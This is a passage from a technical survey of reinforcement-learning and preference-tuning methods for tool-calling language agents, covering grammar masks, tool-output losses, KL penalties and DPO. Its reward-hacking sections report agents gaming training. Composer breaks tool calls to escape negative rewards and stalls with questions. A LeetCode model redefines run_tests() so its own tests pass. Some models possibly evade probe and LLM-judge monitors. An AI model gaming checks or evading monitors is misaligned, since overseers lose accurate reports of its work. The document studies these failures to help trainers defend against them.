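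Gallouédec and Rasul solve this by never re-encoding text that came from the model. The program keeps the sampled tokens in a running list and uses the decoded text only to run the tool. To add the tool's response, it formats a dummy conversation with and without the response, then appends the extra tokens to the list. This works as long as adding a tool message doesn't change the formatting of earlier messages. That was true of 18 of the 19 model families they tested, and a one-line change fixed the exception, Qwen3.

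The list also makes the loss mask easy to build, because the program can record each token's source when appending it. Saved grammar masks can go into the same list.

The method doesn't work when the agent rewrites its own history during a rollout, for example by replacing old turns with a summary to save space. The model then continues from text it never produced in that form. Gallouédec and Rasul recommend treating everything before the last rewrite as a prompt and excluding it from the loss. If the rewrite comes late, this may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

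### Tool output in the loss

Tool responses, such as search results and error messages, are part of a rollout, but standard training leaves them out of the loss because the policy gradient covers only actions that the agent sampled. If the loss included them, training would make the model more likely to predict the tool responses in successful rollouts and less likely to predict the ones in failed rollouts, even when those responses were accurate.

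The responses still contain information about what the agent's actions do. In 2026, several papers began to train on them with a separate loss that doesn't depend on the reward. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, study agents that type commands into a terminal. Their loss has two parts:

L = L_GRPO(action tokens) + λ × L_env(terminal-output tokens)

The second part is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the terminal returned. It trains the model to predict the results of its own commands. The training program has already computed the model's predictions at those positions, so this adds little computation. It also makes failed rollouts useful, which matters because often fewer than 15 percent of the rollouts from the 8-billion-parameter model solved the task.

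The table compares agents after 500 training steps, with λ = 0.05. The first pair of columns gives the success rate on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, and the second pair gives the rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
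| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The doubling on TerminalBench-2.0 involves few successes. Over five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model's successes rose from 12 to 23, and the fine-tuned model's from 34 to 35. The gains on held-out tasks are more convincing. ECHO also made the models better at predicting terminal output in a stronger model's rollouts, while GRPO alone barely changed this.

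A weight of 0.01 to 0.05 on the second loss worked. At 0.2, the agent in some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

When a command is illegal because it fails to parse or breaks the required format, the training program puts a warning in front of the terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues leave these warnings out of the prediction loss because the model memorised them within about 60 steps and had nothing more to learn from them. The loss still includes the terminal's own error messages, which vary with the task.

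Tool output also contains text that nobody could predict, such as random identifiers and product names. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the tokens the model finds least likely, and a random identifier is always unlikely. To address this problem, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, designed PaW, which uses 1 − p as the loss, where p is the probability the model gives the observed token. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the size of the gradient on its logit is then about 0.01 instead of 0.99. PaW also ignores tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, and it trains only on responses to actions the model was uncertain about.

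Its weight decreases as the agent becomes more successful. The weight is 1 minus the ratio of the group's average return to the highest possible return, so a group that averages a quarter of the maximum gets a weight of 0.75, and a group that averages the maximum gets a weight of 0.

PaW raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on the ALFWorld household tasks and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on the WebShop shopping tasks. The gains were smaller where the baseline was stronger. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, improved from 90.8 to 91.8 percent on ALFWorld. The average score on question answering with search rose by about a point for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

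Other work varies when and where it applies the prediction loss. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies it during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, and compares loss masks on 50,000 terminal rollouts in which tool output makes up about 45 percent of the tokens. *Model What Matters* (2026) keeps it in reinforcement learning but uses the agent's next response to choose which parts of an observation to train on.

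A trainer who combines any of these methods with a grammar mask has to turn the mask off for the tool's tokens. The grammar describes the agent's calls. Tool output such as a directory listing or a stack trace is almost never a legal call, so the mask would give most of its tokens a probability of zero.

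## Reward hacking with and without masks

Illegal calls still occur during training because some trainers use no mask, and a mask on syntax doesn't stop semantic failures, such as a second refund on the same order. The trainer must then decide how to count a rollout that contains an illegal call. The usual options are to discard it from the update, penalise it, or let the agent retry the call. If the chosen option doesn't discourage illegal calls enough, an agent can learn to make them because they increase its reward. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent raises the measured reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's purpose.

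### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent, Composer, that reads and edits files and runs terminal commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' real work. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the updated model for regressions and deploys it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

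At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

An update rule that lowers the probability of failed attempts but not of broken calls is enough to explain this behavior without a plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model did it "deliberately". They give no figures for how often Composer broke its calls, how long the behavior took to form or how large the negative reward was. The case therefore rests on a company's report about its own product, although the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand.

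They also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because users who want to get something done will object to cheating. That protection failed here because Cursor had thrown away the examples with broken calls, even though users may well have objected to them.

### How discarding makes broken calls more likely

Suppose that on a hard task the agent either attempts the work with legal calls or writes a broken call. An attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time. Success earns 1 and failure earns −1, so attempts average −0.6. The baseline is 0, and training discards the broken calls.

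On average, the updates make attempts less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so the broken call gains whatever the attempts lose, and no update ever pushes it back down. In a softmax policy, the average push on the broken call's logit is

0.6 × π(attempt) × π(broken)

The push toward breaking calls rises from about 0.006 when the agent breaks 1 percent of its calls to 0.15, or 25 times larger, when it breaks half of them. The habit therefore grows slowly at first, then faster, and keeps growing until the agent hardly ever attempts the task.

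On an easy task with a 90 percent success rate, attempts average 0.8, so the sign flips and broken calls become rarer. A network that can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones will learn to make broken calls only on the hard ones, as Composer did.

The push in this example depends on the baseline. It disappears if the trainer samples several attempts at the same task and computes the baseline from the ones it keeps, because their advantages then average zero. A coding agent in live use normally gives each user one response, so its baseline presumably has to come from other tasks, and attempts at a hard task then score below that baseline.

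Even with a group baseline, the broken call can become more likely. If the agent can choose between an approach that tends to fail and one that tends to succeed, the updates lower the first approach's logit and raise the second's by the same amount, leaving the broken call's logit unchanged. When the agent uses the failing approach more often than the successful one, the sum of the exponentials shrinks, which raises the broken call's probability.

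### What a broken call has to cost

Suppose the trainer keeps the broken calls and gives each one a reward of −c. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Breaking the call pays when −c is greater than 2p − 1, which means

p < (1 − c) / 2

| Penalty c | Breaking the call pays when p is below | Reward for breaking it | Expected reward for trying at p = 0.3 |
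|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 (never) | −1 | −0.4 |

With a baseline of 0, discarding has the same effect as c = 0, since both give the broken call an advantage of zero. With a penalty of c = 0.2, breaking the call is still the better choice on any task that the agent fails more than 60 percent of the time. At c = 1, a broken call receives the same penalty as a failed attempt, so an attempt with any chance of success is better.

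The penalty needed for an illegal action therefore depends on the reward for a legal but wrong answer. If that reward is 0 instead of −1, any penalty above zero is enough.

A penalty much harsher than that can discourage agents from using tools at all, because they also make malformed calls by accident. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with its tools and 50 percent without them, but one in ten tool-using rollouts ends early because of an accidental malformed call. With c = 1, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 with tools and 0 without them. With c = 2, the expected reward with tools falls to −0.02, so the agent does better by never using them.

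Penalties also work poorly once the agent makes an invalid call in every rollout. If the baseline comes from a group of rollouts, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. A trainer has to introduce the penalty while the agent still sometimes attempts the task.

### Malformed calls in published training recipes

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, tried two ways of handling malformed tool calls while training agents to answer questions by searching the web. They first returned the parser's error message to the agent and let it continue. This worked reasonably well for Qwen3-8B, but the smaller Qwen3-4B often collapsed after about 40 training steps into writing large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. They then ended any rollout as soon as it contained a malformed call and gave it a reward of −0.2.

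They don't explain the collapse. One possible cause is that GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, which reinforces a broken call whenever the agent recovers from it and answers correctly. That doesn't explain why the larger model didn't collapse.

With a penalty of 0.2, breaking the call is never the better choice in this recipe, because a well-formed answer earns 0 if it is wrong and more if it is at least partly right. If right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, the same penalty could make breaking the call better than giving an answer that is likely to be wrong.

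*Agent-as-Tool* (2025) penalizes malformed output far more harshly, with a reward of −2. Well-formed output earns its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This also discourages malformed output, but it can distort the comparison between answers. In a group with four right answers, four wrong ones and four malformed outputs, the average reward is −0.33. The wrong answers score 0, which gives them an advantage of 0.33, so the update makes them more likely until malformed outputs become rarer.

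*Agent World Model* (2026) treats a wide range of mistakes as format violations. The agent must list the available tools exactly once, as its first call, and must not call any tool that isn't on the list. Its arguments must fit the schema, and every call must get a response without an error. These rules are meant to save computation and keep fundamentally broken rollouts from earning rewards. The rule against errors goes beyond format, since a correctly formed request for a missing record may return an error. This rule gives the agent a reason to avoid any call that might fail, even if the call would be informative.

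#### Recipes that discard

*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a narrower filter than Cursor's, discarding a rollout only if the answer is wrong and no tool call succeeded. The filter keeps wrong answers with at least one successful call because they show how tool output affects the reasoning. The paper contrasts this with SimpleTIR, an earlier method that filters on format alone.

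The narrower filter can also be exploited because, among rollouts whose calls all fail, it drops those with wrong answers and keeps those with right ones. Suppose ordinary rollouts succeed half the time, with rewards of 1 and −1, so the baseline is 0 and their advantages average 0. If a rollout whose calls all fail still guesses the right answer one time in ten, it contributes an advantage of 1 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 0.1. Training then slightly favors failing every call over using the tools properly. A group baseline doesn't remove this incentive, although it did for plain discarding. Agents may not find this exploit in practice, especially if lucky guesses are rare.

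Rollouts that never finish raise the same issue. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes a rollout from the update if it has too many turns, grows too long or gives no final answer. This is meant to stabilise training without discouraging long exploration, but an agent can in principle avoid a bad score by never answering.

Zeng and colleagues compromise on the 10 to 15 percent of their rollouts that hit a limit. They give each of these rollouts a reward of −0.2 and count that reward in the group's average, but leave the rollout's tokens out of the loss. This raises the finished rollouts' rewards relative to the average, so the agent still has some incentive to finish.

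This can also reinforce wrong answers. If three rollouts end in wrong answers worth 0 and a fourth gets −0.2 for running too long, the average is −0.05 and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0.05. GRPO normally divides this advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises it to about 0.58. The only updates from this group then make the wrong answers more likely.

Cursor skips both steps, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct. It also keeps over-long rollouts in the loss, because masking them showed no benefit in small experiments. The report cites mixed results from others, including one case in which masking made outputs grow too quickly. Such growth is to be expected, since masking removes the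 penalty for running past the limit.

#### Retries and hints

When an agent has to retry after a malformed tool call, it still has to finish the task, so the malformed call no longer lets it avoid a likely failure. *ClawGym II* (2026) trains agents inside existing agent programs such as OpenClaw, which prompts the model again after a malformed call. The trainer stores the attempts as branches of a tree, keeps the branch with the longest valid continuation and discards the abandoned ones.

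A weaker version of Composer's problem can remain. When a rollout fails, the update lowers the probability of the legal calls on the surviving branch but not of the malformed calls on the abandoned branches. Malformed calls may therefore become more likely in situations that usually end in failure. ClawGym II also discards the whole rollout if the tree has too many branches, so an agent that made enough malformed calls could still avoid a negative reward.

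All these methods give the agent one score for a rollout that may contain hundreds of steps. A trade-press article, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, describes a method used in a later version of Composer that targets individual mistakes. Where the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the trainer inserts a short hint into the context. It then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities the model gives at that point with the hint. This can make the mistaken call less likely even if the rollout succeeded. The trainer must locate the mistake, which is usually easy for illegal calls.

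### Legal ways to avoid failing

A hard mask prevents broken calls, but the agent can still score better by legally avoiding a task it is likely to fail. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1 and avoidance earns e, avoidance has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of success, p, is below (1 + e) / 2. With e = 0, that covers every task the agent fails more than half the time, as with the discarded calls.

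Composer's second exploit was of this kind. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since Cursor didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Asking a question is legal under any sensible schema. If Cursor hadn't intervened, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't say how. Jackson and colleagues do not link the two exploits, so these cases are not evidence that blocking one caused the other.

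Questions are harder to penalize correctly than broken calls. A broken call is never useful, so the trainer can penalize it as heavily as a failure. A clarifying question is sometimes the best response, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Suppose an attempt has a 40 percent chance of success on two tasks, one with a vague request and one that is hard to program. On both, the expected reward is −0.2 for an attempt and 0 for a question. No fixed penalty for questions would lead the agent to ask about the vague task and attempt the hard one. The reward has to depend on whether the question was needed, for example on whether the user's answer contained information that the agent could not have found in the code.

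Similarly, an agent with a `none` option can decline too often, and an agent with a search tool can keep searching instead of answering. The agent can even still produce a broken call if the grammar lets it add digits to an amount until it reaches the length limit. If the trainer then leaves over-long rollouts out of the loss, the agent can again use broken calls to avoid a penalty, which the mask was supposed to prevent.

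Other undesirable habits were also legal. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. It also penalises the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor adds rewards like these when monitoring reveals a new habit, so the model has already begun to learn it.

An agent can also satisfy rules about format with responses that have little content. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small models on simple games and subtracted 0.1 from the reward when a response lacked the required reasoning and answer sections. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average reasoning section still shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some rollouts earned high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning. A grammar that forced the model to write the tags around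 its reasoning would not have prevented this. The shorter reasoning may have been harmless, though, since a version trained without reasoning scored 20.7 percent on Sokoban, compared with 21.5 percent for the version trained with it.

### Shortcuts inside a grammar

*GrammarRL* directly tests whether a mask prevents reward hacking, because it applies the mask to every output in training and testing. One of its rewards favours outputs to which a frozen model assigns high probability, and the other favours outputs from which that model can reconstruct the input. The two rewards led to different legal shortcuts when each was used alone.

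The first reward encouraged uninformative output. The task was to extract names from news sentences, and the grammar always allowed the model to leave a field empty. The untrained 1B model left 8.56 percent of the fields empty when they should have contained a name. After training on the first reward alone, it left 23.71 percent of them empty.

Training on the second reward alone cut this to 2.12 percent, but the model then seems to have put wrong names in fields or filled fields that should have stayed empty. Its overall score was 54.8, compared with 59.7 under the first reward and 62.5 for the best mixture.

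On the sign-language task, the first reward produced many bare `X` labels, which carry almost no information about the sentence. One output from a beam search on the untrained model shows why. It replaced three content words with `X`, yet the frozen model gave it an average log-probability of −1.02 per token, close to the correct translation's −0.98.

Under the second reward, bare `X` labels fell from 115 to 51 across a test set of 2,000 sentences, but the number of structural "trap tokens" rose. These are labels that the grammar forces the model to complete after it chooses a harmless-looking opening. In one example, the untrained model began with `THE`, a likely first token, and then had to finish one of the legal labels with that opening, which included `THEREFORE-DESC`. As the weight on the second reward rose from zero to one, `THERE-DESC` went from 33 occurrences to 140 and `THEREFORE-DESC`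 from 7 to 36.

A model can learn a shortcut and still improve. The 1B model trained on the first reward extracted names better than the untrained model, even though it left almost three times as many fields wrongly empty. The worst damage came from training the 8B model on the second reward, which lowered its score on CoNLL, the dataset of news sentences, from 0.752 to 0.597. The error counts come from the 1B model, so they suggest but don't establish why the 8B model's score fell.

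All these outputs were legal. A trainer who tracked only the share of outputs that fit the grammar would have seen 100 percent throughout.

### Masking out a known exploit

A trainer can also use a mask as a defence, by removing an action that the environment would accept but that makes a known exploit possible. An experiment with programming problems from LeetCode, a coding-practice site, contains such an exploit. The environment loads a function called `run_tests()`, runs the model's code, and then calls the function to check the answer. The model can therefore define its own `run_tests()` that always passes. The prompt includes the function's name but doesn't mention that the model can redefine it.

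A mask could stop the model from writing `def run_tests`. But Python also lets a program replace a function by assigning a new value to its name, or by running code it has assembled from pieces of text. A token mask can't block every way of doing this. The trainer can prevent it more reliably in the environment, by loading the real test function after the model's code has run.

General-purpose tools cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a mask removes a `delete_file` tool but leaves the terminal available, the agent can still delete files with a command. Masking works best when the set of actions is small and only one of them leads to the exploit.

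A mask that blocks a known exploit doesn't block exploits nobody has identified, or other legal routes to the same result. With the mask on, the rollouts also don't show whether the network still favours the blocked action. The trainer can at least check whether that preference is growing by recording how much probability the mask removes from the action at each step.

### Penalising flagged rollouts or dropping them

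When a trainer can't block an exploit, a monitor can look for it in finished rollouts. The trainer then either subtracts a penalty from each flagged rollout's reward or screens the rollout, leaving it out of the update. Cursor faced the same choice with broken calls, but a monitor for reward hacking can misclassify rollouts.

The LeetCode experiment compared the two by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Correct code earned 3 points and proper formatting 0.5. Each defence had three training runs. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. Without a defence, it discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After this undefended training, 79 percent of its answers to 113 test problems passed only the model's own tests, and another 14 percent solved the problem but still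 replaced the test function.

With a perfect monitor, both defences worked. Hacking stayed near zero with a penalty of 3 points and reached 0.9 percent with screening. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, for reasons that remain unclear.

The 0.9 percent is small but informative, because no hacked rollout contributed to those updates. The monitor flagged a fake test function only when the answer was wrong. Correct answers with a fake test function passed and earned full reward, and the model replaced the function increasingly often. Penalties made the flagged rollouts less likely, and probably made the model less likely to replace the function at all.

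The gap widened with less accurate monitors:

- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80 percent accurate during training. No run learned to hack with penalties, but one of three did with screening.
- A second language model acting as judge was only about 50 percent accurate, though it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. Penalties still gave some protection, while two of the three screened runs learned to hack.
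- Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screened runs and one penalised run.

Screening's one advantage was that, at the same monitor accuracy, screened models scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on programming than penalized models (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening wastes a rollout, whereas under a penalty it trains the model against writing honest code.

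The case for penalizing illegal calls is strong because a program can usually check exactly whether a call was illegal, so there are few false alarms. It is less clear whether to penalize what a monitor flags if that monitor often flags honest work.

Penalties can also be too small for the monitor's accuracy. In one run, the monitor missed a tenth of the hacks. A caught hack earned 0.5 points after the penalty and a missed one 3.5, so hacking averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. Ordinary wrong answers earned 0.5, and the updates therefore favoured hacking over honest failure. If the monitor catches a share r of the hacks, the penalty C has to satisfy

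3.5 − r × C < 0.5, or C > 3 / r

With r = 0.9, the penalty must be above 3.33. Raising it to 4 would lower the average for hacking to −0.1, but it would also punish false alarms more severely.

Screening fails differently, because removing each flagged rollout leaves less data in the update. In one run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge became less accurate and began to flag nearly all of them. The few hacks it missed then made up almost all the remaining data, and hacking became the dominant behavior within a few steps.

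In the runs that learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The models may have been learning to evade it through longer answers or misleading code comments, but there were too few of these runs to be sure. All the results come from one small model and one loophole. The researchers had built the loophole themselves, so they could tell a perfect monitor exactly what to look for. With either a penalty or screening, a hack that the monitor misses still earns its full reward.

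## Masks in preference-based fine-tuning

RLHF and DPO both compare the agent with a frozen reference model, so a trainer who uses a mask has to decide whether to apply it to the reference as well.

No published study appears to compare training the same agent on the same preferences with and without masked probabilities. The conclusions below about which probabilities to use follow from the formulas and have not been tested experimentally.

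### The KL penalty against an unmasked reference

The KL divergence between two distributions is the average, over samples from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Write π′ for the masked policy, π_ref for the unmasked reference, π′_ref for the masked reference and Z_ref for the reference's legal mass. For a legal action a, π_ref(a) = Z_ref × π′_ref(a), so

KL(π′, π_ref) = Σ π′(a) log [π′(a) / (Z_ref × π′_ref(a))] = KL(π′, π′_ref) − log Z_ref

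KL(π′, π′_ref) measures how far the agent's choice among legal actions has moved from the reference's. The remaining term, −log Z_ref, is a penalty for restricting the agent to legal actions. If the reference gives legal actions a total probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whichever legal action the agent takes.

At any single step, the surcharge is the same for every legal action, so it doesn't favor one over another, and a baseline removes it from the update. It can still mislead a trainer who uses the KL divergence to detect drift, because an agent that chooses exactly as the masked reference would still has a divergence of 4.6 nats. Some training programs adjust the penalty's weight to keep the divergence near a target, and they would raise the weight unnecessarily.

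### How the surcharge favours some calls over others

Over a whole call, the surcharges add up, and different calls pass through positions with different legal masses. With β as the weight of the penalty, the agent in effect earns

R(w) + β log (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

for a string w, where R(w) is the reward model's score and the Zs are the reference's legal masses along w. The ordinary penalty for moving away from the masked reference comes on top.

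In the earlier PyTorch example, the product of legal masses was about 0.0035 for `matrix_power` and 0.95 for the correct function. The negative logs of these products are 5.7 and 0.05 nats, so with β = 0.1 the wrong function starts with about 0.56 less reward than the correct one.

Masking both models removes this handicap. Each version of the penalty has a different best policy, which follows from the standard solution to a KL-penalised objective (∝ means "proportional to", and w must be legal):

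- With an unmasked reference, the best policy is ∝ P_ref(w) × exp(R(w)/β).
- With a masked reference, it is ∝ M_ref(w) × exp(R(w)/β).

If all legal outputs earn the same reward, training with the unmasked reference leads to Q, the reference's distribution conditioned on legality, while training with the masked reference leads to M, the distribution that token masking skews. In the binary example, an agent trained to the optimum would write `00000` one time in 17 with the unmasked reference and half the time with the masked one. The surcharge's bias relative to M is exactly the correction that turns M into Q.

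That correction isn't always desirable. Suppose the shop adds a tool that takes dates in an unusual format, and the reference puts only half its probability on legal tokens at each of ten positions. The added penalty is 6.9 nats, or 0.69 points of reward at β = 0.1. The agent will then tend to avoid the new tool in favour of a familiar one, even if the reference correctly ranked the new tool higher and put probability on illegal tokens only in the date.

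An unmasked reference therefore makes sense when low legal mass usually means the mask forced a call the model didn't intend, while masking both the policy and the reference makes more sense when it usually means the formatting was unfamiliar. A trainer can read a few dozen calls with low legal mass to see which cause is more common.

### Four ways to compute the penalty

Training code usually estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens by subtracting the reference's log-probability from the policy's. As with the importance ratio, the mask may apply to either log-probability, both or neither. The table shows what each combination adds to the fully masked estimate at one position, where Z_θ is the policy's legal mass.

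| Policy | Reference | Added to the estimate | Example: Z_ref = 0.01, Z_θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | 0 | 0 |
| Masked | Unmasked | −log Z_ref | 4.6 |
| Unmasked | Unmasked | log Z_θ − log Z_ref | 2.3 |
| Unmasked | Masked | log Z_θ | −2.3 |

With both models unmasked, the estimate rises as the policy becomes better at writing legal calls on its own. *GrammarRL* uses this combination on its masked samples, and its loss contains the difference in log-probabilities directly. The reference's log-probability is constant, so it drops out of the gradient. The policy's log-probability splits into a masked log-probability, whose gradient averages zero over masked samples, and the legal-mass terms. If the code differentiates the loss as written, then on average the penalty on the sampled outputs only lowers legal mass and doesn't pull the policy towards the reference. This averaging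 doesn't apply to the one beam-search output in each group, which the penalty also covers. The reward term can easily outweigh the push towards lower legal mass, and *GrammarRL* keeps its mask on at test time, so legal mass matters less then.

DeepSeek estimates the divergence with a different formula, ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. This estimator is never negative, and it is correct on average if ρ averages 1. With a masked policy and an unmasked reference, ρ averages Z_ref, the reference's legal mass, so the estimate is too low by 1 − Z_ref on average. If Z_ref is 0.01, the unmasked reference adds 3.6 nats to the average estimate, rather than the 4.6 it adds to the true divergence.

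When DeepSeek describes saving the sampling mask, it mentions the sampler and the updated policy but not the reference policy. As with the importance ratio, omitting the mask would usually matter far more for a grammar than for top-p sampling. Whether to mask the reference policy matters only if training penalizes divergence from it, and DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

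### A reward model that has seen only legal outputs

If all the outputs that people compared were generated under a mask, the reward model's training data contains no illegal outputs. Training minimises −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the better output, y⁻ the worse one, r the model's score and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss does not specify what score an illegal output should get. The illegal call `refund(order=4471, amount=20` lacks only a closing bracket, so a reward model that scores mainly on content might give it almost the same score as the correct call. There seem to be no published measurements of how reward models trained this way score illegal outputs.

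Without a hard mask, the agent could learn to write broken calls that the reward model happens to score highly. A hard mask prevents this because no illegal output reaches the reward model.

A program can check legality first and pass only legal outputs to the learned model. Zhang and colleagues do this in VAM, the chess method described earlier, with an engine as the judge and a fixed penalty for moves outside the allowed list.

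A fixed penalty for illegal outputs is harder to set with a learned reward model, because the model's training loss depends only on score differences between outputs for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. If the legal outputs for some prompt score between −5 and −3, a penalty of −2 gives an illegal call the highest score. Setting the illegal score a fixed distance below the lowest legal score for the same prompt avoids this.

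The trainer could also add illegal outputs to the reward model's data as the rejected responses in some preference pairs. Too many such pairs might teach the reward model to detect syntax errors, which a parser already does perfectly, and make it worse at judging content.

### The DPO loss, masked and unmasked

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective. The best policy π* for a reward R satisfies

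R(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log N

where N is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, apply this to whole rollouts of an agent. If the chance that y⁺ beats y⁻ is σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), N cancels, and the trainer can fit the policy without a reward model:

L = −log σ( β × [ log π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

The part in square brackets is the margin. It grows when training raises the better output relative to the worse one, compared with the reference. (Many papers, including *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), write N as Z(x). It has nothing to do with legal mass.)

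Masking does not change this loss for a single decision between two legal actions. Each unmasked log-probability equals the masked one plus log Z_θ for the policy, or log Z_ref for the reference. Both terms are the same for the two actions, so they cancel in the subtraction.

For sequences, the terms cancel only up to the point where the two outputs diverge:

unmasked margin = masked margin + Σ log(Z_θ/Z_ref) along y⁺ − Σ log(Z_θ/Z_ref) along y⁻

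Unmasked DPO can thus widen the margin by raising legal mass along the preferred output or by lowering it along the rejected one. Legal mass can also move in either direction under the policy gradient, but in DPO the direction depends on the preference labels rather than the advantages.

Suppose a customer wants money back, so the better output is `refund(order=4471, amount=20)` and the worse one is `replace(order=4471)`. After `replace(order=4471`, the only legal token is the closing bracket. Unmasked DPO lowers the probability of that bracket along with the rest of the worse output, even though the mistake was the choice of tool. The model is then more likely to get the call wrong when another customer does need a replacement. With masked scoring, the bracket has a probability of 1 under both the trained model and the reference model, so it adds nothing to the update, which concentrates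 on the choice of tool.

A loss mask can achieve part of this with less work. *AVERT-VLN* (2026), which trains a robot-navigation model, averages each output's log-probability over selected tokens only, using the same tokens for the policy and the reference. A trainer of tool-calling agents could similarly leave out every token that the grammar forces. The loss would still include the legal-mass terms at positions with two or more legal tokens.

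### Better choices and a lower legal mass

A preference-tuned agent can keep improving its choices under a mask while losing the ability to act legally without it. Suppose a state has two legal actions, *a* and *b*, and people prefer *a*. The reference policy assigns each a probability of 0.01 and the remaining 0.98 to illegal actions. After training, the policy assigns 0.001 to *a* and 0.0001 to *b*. The table compares this policy with another that has the same margin.

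| | a | b | Legal mass | Share of a under the mask | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Trained policy | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 91% | 0.585 |
| Alternative policy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 91% | 0.585 |

The trained policy appears successful only with the mask on. It then picks a 91 percent of the time, but without the mask it acts legally about once in 900 attempts, down from once in 50 for the reference policy. The DPO loss is the same for this policy and the alternative, which puts 100 times as much probability on legal actions, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. Masked scoring wouldn't help either, because the example has only one step.

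Such a fall has to come through shared weights, because the DPO gradient doesn't cause it alone. If every action had its own logit, a DPO update from the reference policy would raise a's logit and lower b's by the same amount, which would slightly increase the legal mass. With shared weights, if a and b are similar calls, lowering b's logit also lowers a's, much as failed attempts to descend in a corridor made an agent less likely to descend on a staircase.

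A KL penalty offers little protection. If the penalty compares the masked policy with the reference, masked or unmasked, it doesn't depend on the policy's legal mass. Even the divergence between the unmasked policy and the unmasked reference is only about 0.016 nats here, assuming the illegal actions keep their relative probabilities. It is this small because the reference already gave the illegal actions 98 percent of the probability, and the policy raises that only to 99.89 percent.

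*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that a mask's guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". The simplest safeguard is to record the policy's legal mass alongside its preference accuracy.

Adding a supervised loss on the better output would also counteract the fall, because that loss depends on a's actual probability. With equal weights on the two losses, the total is 2.65 for the reference, 3.75 for the trained policy and 1.44 for the alternative. In multi-token calls, the supervised loss must use unmasked probabilities, because a masked loss does not depend on legal mass either.

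### Pairs with an illegal member

Suppose the better output is `refund(order=4471, amount=20)` and the worse one is `refund(order=4471)`, which lacks the required amount. The two are identical through the order number. Without a mask, training on this pair makes the model more likely to write a comma after the order number and less likely to write the closing bracket there. This teaches the model the format of a refund call, but not whether a refund was a good idea.

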